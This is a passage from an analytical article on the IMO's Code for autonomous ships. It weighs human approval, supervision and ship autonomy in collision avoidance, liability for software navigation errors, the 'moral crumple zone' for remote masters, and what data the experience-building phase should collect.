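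Under the IMO's approach, a human supervises manoeuvres and can override them. The 2025 draft, with its qualified remote operators and single responsible master, suggests that the shipmasters' and seafarers' federations accept this approach as long as the people are competent. Stig Ole Johnsen and Ole Andreas Alsos of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology defend a version they call "meaningful human control", in which people keep situation awareness, the authority to decide and the ability to intervene. In *Book Review*, The Maritime Executive's article on their 2026 book on the subject, Johnsen argues that removing people from the bridge or the control loop will not by itself make ships safe, and that designers first have to understand the work operators actually do. This is a good argument against removing people carelessly, but it doesn't establish that a supervisor improves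 on well-tested software in an ordinary encounter.

Makers are closest to the view that a ship should act alone within tested limits and fall back safely outside them. Avikus and its partners want to leave the bridge empty in the open ocean, and Tervo of ABB thinks automation works best in calm open water. They still keep someone on call. Their best argument is that a human who takes over late adds risk. A person who takes control two miles from an oncoming tanker has to find a new manoeuvre when there is little time left for a safe one, and may cancel a turn that would have worked.

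The three arrangements fail in different ways in the head-on encounter.

| Arrangement | If the software's plan is wrong | If the person is late |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Nothing happens unless the person accepts the mistake | The ship keeps heading for the tanker |
| A person supervises and can override | The ship carries out the mistake unless the person stops it | The ship turns as planned |
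| The ship acts alone within its limits | The ship carries out the mistake | The ship turns as planned or enters a fallback state |

Approval is therefore best when there is plenty of time and dangerous when there is not. A sensible design could use all three in one encounter. At six miles the operator approves or changes the plan, at four miles the ship announces that it will turn unless someone objects, and at two miles it avoids the collision without waiting for anyone.

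This depends on the ship detecting when it is approaching the limits of the conditions it was designed for. Liam Talbot of IMarEST, the marine engineers' institute, asks in the institute's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* (2026) how a ship can do this, and what evidence would show that its fallback behaviour is safe. Talbot does not regard these questions as arguments against the Code, and expects them to be much harder to answer for a harbour tug among crewed traffic than for a coastal survey vessel. Fifty successful trials of a fallback in open water would not show that it works beside a busy quay. Until a maker can answer both questions for a particular ship and place, human supervision is the more defensible choice there, despite its weaknesses.

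### Does a responsible person make the ship safe?

Regulators often point to the human master as a safeguard. For this to work when the software makes a mistake, the person has to notice it, understand what is wrong, have time to act and have controls that respond. One missing condition is enough for the safeguard to fail:

chance of a rescue = notice × understand × time × controls

Each factor is the chance that its condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. The master is fully responsible in every case, but if the first three factors are 90 per cent each and the controls work 99 per cent of the time, the person saves the ship in 72 cases out of 100. That figure drops to 40 if the problem appears so late that there is enough time in only half the cases.

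These percentages are invented, but similar failures have happened. Half the participants missed the gorilla, officers in Storfjorden thought dangerous interventions were sound, the master was called too late to avoid the tanker, and the autopilot blocked the controls on *Manawanui*.

Responsibility could still make a difference before the voyage. A master who must answer for the ship has a strong reason to refuse a fourth ship, demand a working microphone or insist on earlier warnings, but needs the authority to do so. SOLAS bars owners from stopping a master making decisions that the master considers necessary for safety, and under the MASS Code the company's safety management system should preserve the master's overriding authority. A master ashore who starts a shift when the ships are already at sea may find that authority hard to use. The centre should therefore let masters refuse a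 ship at the start of a watch and have someone else available to take it.

### Blame without control

Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* that the IMO's earlier review of its rules left three legal issues open: the master's legal role, the responsibilities of remote operators, and liability for decisions made by autonomous systems. The Code partly settles the first two but does not decide who is liable for those decisions.

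Suppose the container ship turns behind the ferry as planned and hits the fishing boat. The software had discarded the boat's weak radar echo, the display marked only the ferry, and the master ashore was dealing with an engine fault on another ship. The master is the easiest person to identify, and investigators can easily say the master should have looked at the radar.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The risk is greatest where supervision cannot work. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project studied whether operators ashore can detect and diagnose a vessel's hazardous deviations in time to act. If they can't, holding them responsible punishes them for events they could not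 influence and reduces the pressure on the people who designed the ship and set its staffing.

Defenders of a named master reply that the officer on the ferry needs someone to call by radio, the coastguard needs someone who can carry out an order, and a court needs someone whose decisions it can examine. Without a master, they argue, each company involved could blame the software or another company.

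This is a convincing reason to have a master, but not to blame the master by default. Someone can answer the radio and explain what happened without being at fault. People seeking compensation can usually sue the shipowner instead, or have the ship arrested as security for the claim.

A shipowner's liability for lost cargo is uncertain when software navigates. Under the rules that govern most cargo shipments, an owner must take proper care to provide a seaworthy ship but is generally not liable to cargo owners for the crew's errors in navigation. The Maritime Executive's *Will owners of autonomous ships be liable for autonomous mistakes* reports an argument that the software might count as the equivalent of the watch officer. Its mistakes would then be errors of navigation, and the owner might not have to pay for the cargo.

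One weakness in the argument is that a software fault, unlike a mistake an officer makes at sea, may have been on board when the ship left port, which makes it look more like a defect in the ship. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that a defective passage plan, prepared before departure, had made the container ship *CMA CGM Libra* unseaworthy. A court could treat defective navigation software the same way.

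Friedman raises a related problem with pollution. The law of the sea defines pollution as something that people introduce into the environment, so a spill caused purely by an autonomous system might not count. But the definition also covers indirect introduction, and a company that sends an autonomous tanker to sea has arguably introduced the oil indirectly.

Strict liability would avoid some of these disputes, because the owner would pay whether or not anyone had been at fault. The family of a drowned fisherman, for example, would be compensated without having to prove a software fault or a mistake by the master, though a prosecutor would still have to decide whether to charge the master. Owners of oil tankers are already strictly liable for oil pollution. At the May 2026 session, one state wanted the preamble of the Code to stress liability, possibly including strict liability for ships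 with higher levels of autonomy, but the adopted preamble does not mention it.

Answering that question fairly requires good records. Under the Code, investigators should be able to reconstruct the ship's operation from logged data, including remote operations and automated decisions. The Code sets a minimum storage time of 30 days and calls for a means of protecting data on board after an incident. For the fishing boat, the log should show that the radar detected an echo and the software dropped it. It should also record what was on the master's screen and which other ships needed attention at the time. Without those two records, investigators would know only what the master could have seen on a perfect display, and judging the master by that would be much harsher.

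This matters more because several companies may be involved. A separate firm may run the remote operations centre for several shipowners, under its own safety management system. The master may work for one company, the ship may belong to a second, and a third may have written the software. Paragraph 10.5 calls for software to be traceable to the entities that develop, deploy or operate it. An investigator can then look beyond the control room to those entities, but the Code does not divide the responsibility among them.

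An investigator could apply the four conditions from the previous calculation to the master's case. If the master had a clear warning, enough time and working controls but was watching a film, it is reasonable to blame the master personally. The case of the *NCL Salten* officer, who was charged after falling asleep on watch with the alarm switched off, is closer to this one. If the display hid the boat, or the company had given the master more ships than one person could follow, whoever made that choice is mainly responsible.

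### What the experience-building phase would measure

The IMO's committee has not yet decided how to collect experience with the Code and next meets in December 2026. The working group at the previous session was supposed to draft a framework if time allowed, but it did not have time.

The December group has a draft list of tasks. It should develop the framework, a reporting template with defined data fields, and specifications for a shared data repository. It should also tell the IMO's specialist sub-committees which parts of the Code to review. Governments and industry have already made several proposals:

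- Japan wants a defined purpose, a standard feedback form and three categories of feedback.
- South Korea proposes three stages, modelled on the IMO's experience-building phase for ballast water.
- Norway and its co-sponsors want to draw on experience with other IMO instruments.
- One Sea, an association of companies that develop autonomous shipping, asks for standardised data, strict deadlines and a record of barriers to new technology.

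Delegations disagreed about the pace. Some warned against putting the 2030 target ahead of the quality of the rules, and several wanted the binding code to take effect in 2036 instead of 2032. Others did not want reporting to become a burden.

*IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, written by Shahbakhsh and published by the industry body Shipping Australia, gives the most detailed suggestions on what to record. Shahbakhsh recommends that reports include the sea area, the mode of operation and the time spent in it, where the master was, and whether control was individual, shared, transferred or unclear. They should also distinguish trials from commercial service and cover near misses and failed transfers of control. Shahbakhsh wants operators to describe in their own words what made an intervention difficult, and warns that evidence from narrow, promotional trials could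 create false confidence.

This is a good list, but it needs totals as well as incidents. A company with four failed transfers of control out of 400 would have a failure rate of 1 per cent, and a company with one failure out of 20 would have a rate of 5 per cent, but incident counts alone would make the first look worse. The template should include the number of transfers, manoeuvres and supervised hours, including those in which nothing went wrong, as well as the number of interventions and whether independent experts later judged them necessary.

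A clean record will not prove much at first. After 300 transfers without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Few ships will operate under the voluntary Code in its early years, so pooling data is the only realistic way to get a large number of transfers. The repository should also accept reports from ships outside the Code, such as Japan's coastal vessels and Norway's electric ships, because most of the experience comes from such ships.

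Companies have a reason not to report a failed handover, especially if a prosecutor might read the report. Aviation authorities have dealt with this by running confidential reporting schemes that protect people who report honest mistakes. The draft tasks for December do not mention such protection. If the committee leaves it out, the repository may end up containing mostly reports of successful voyages.
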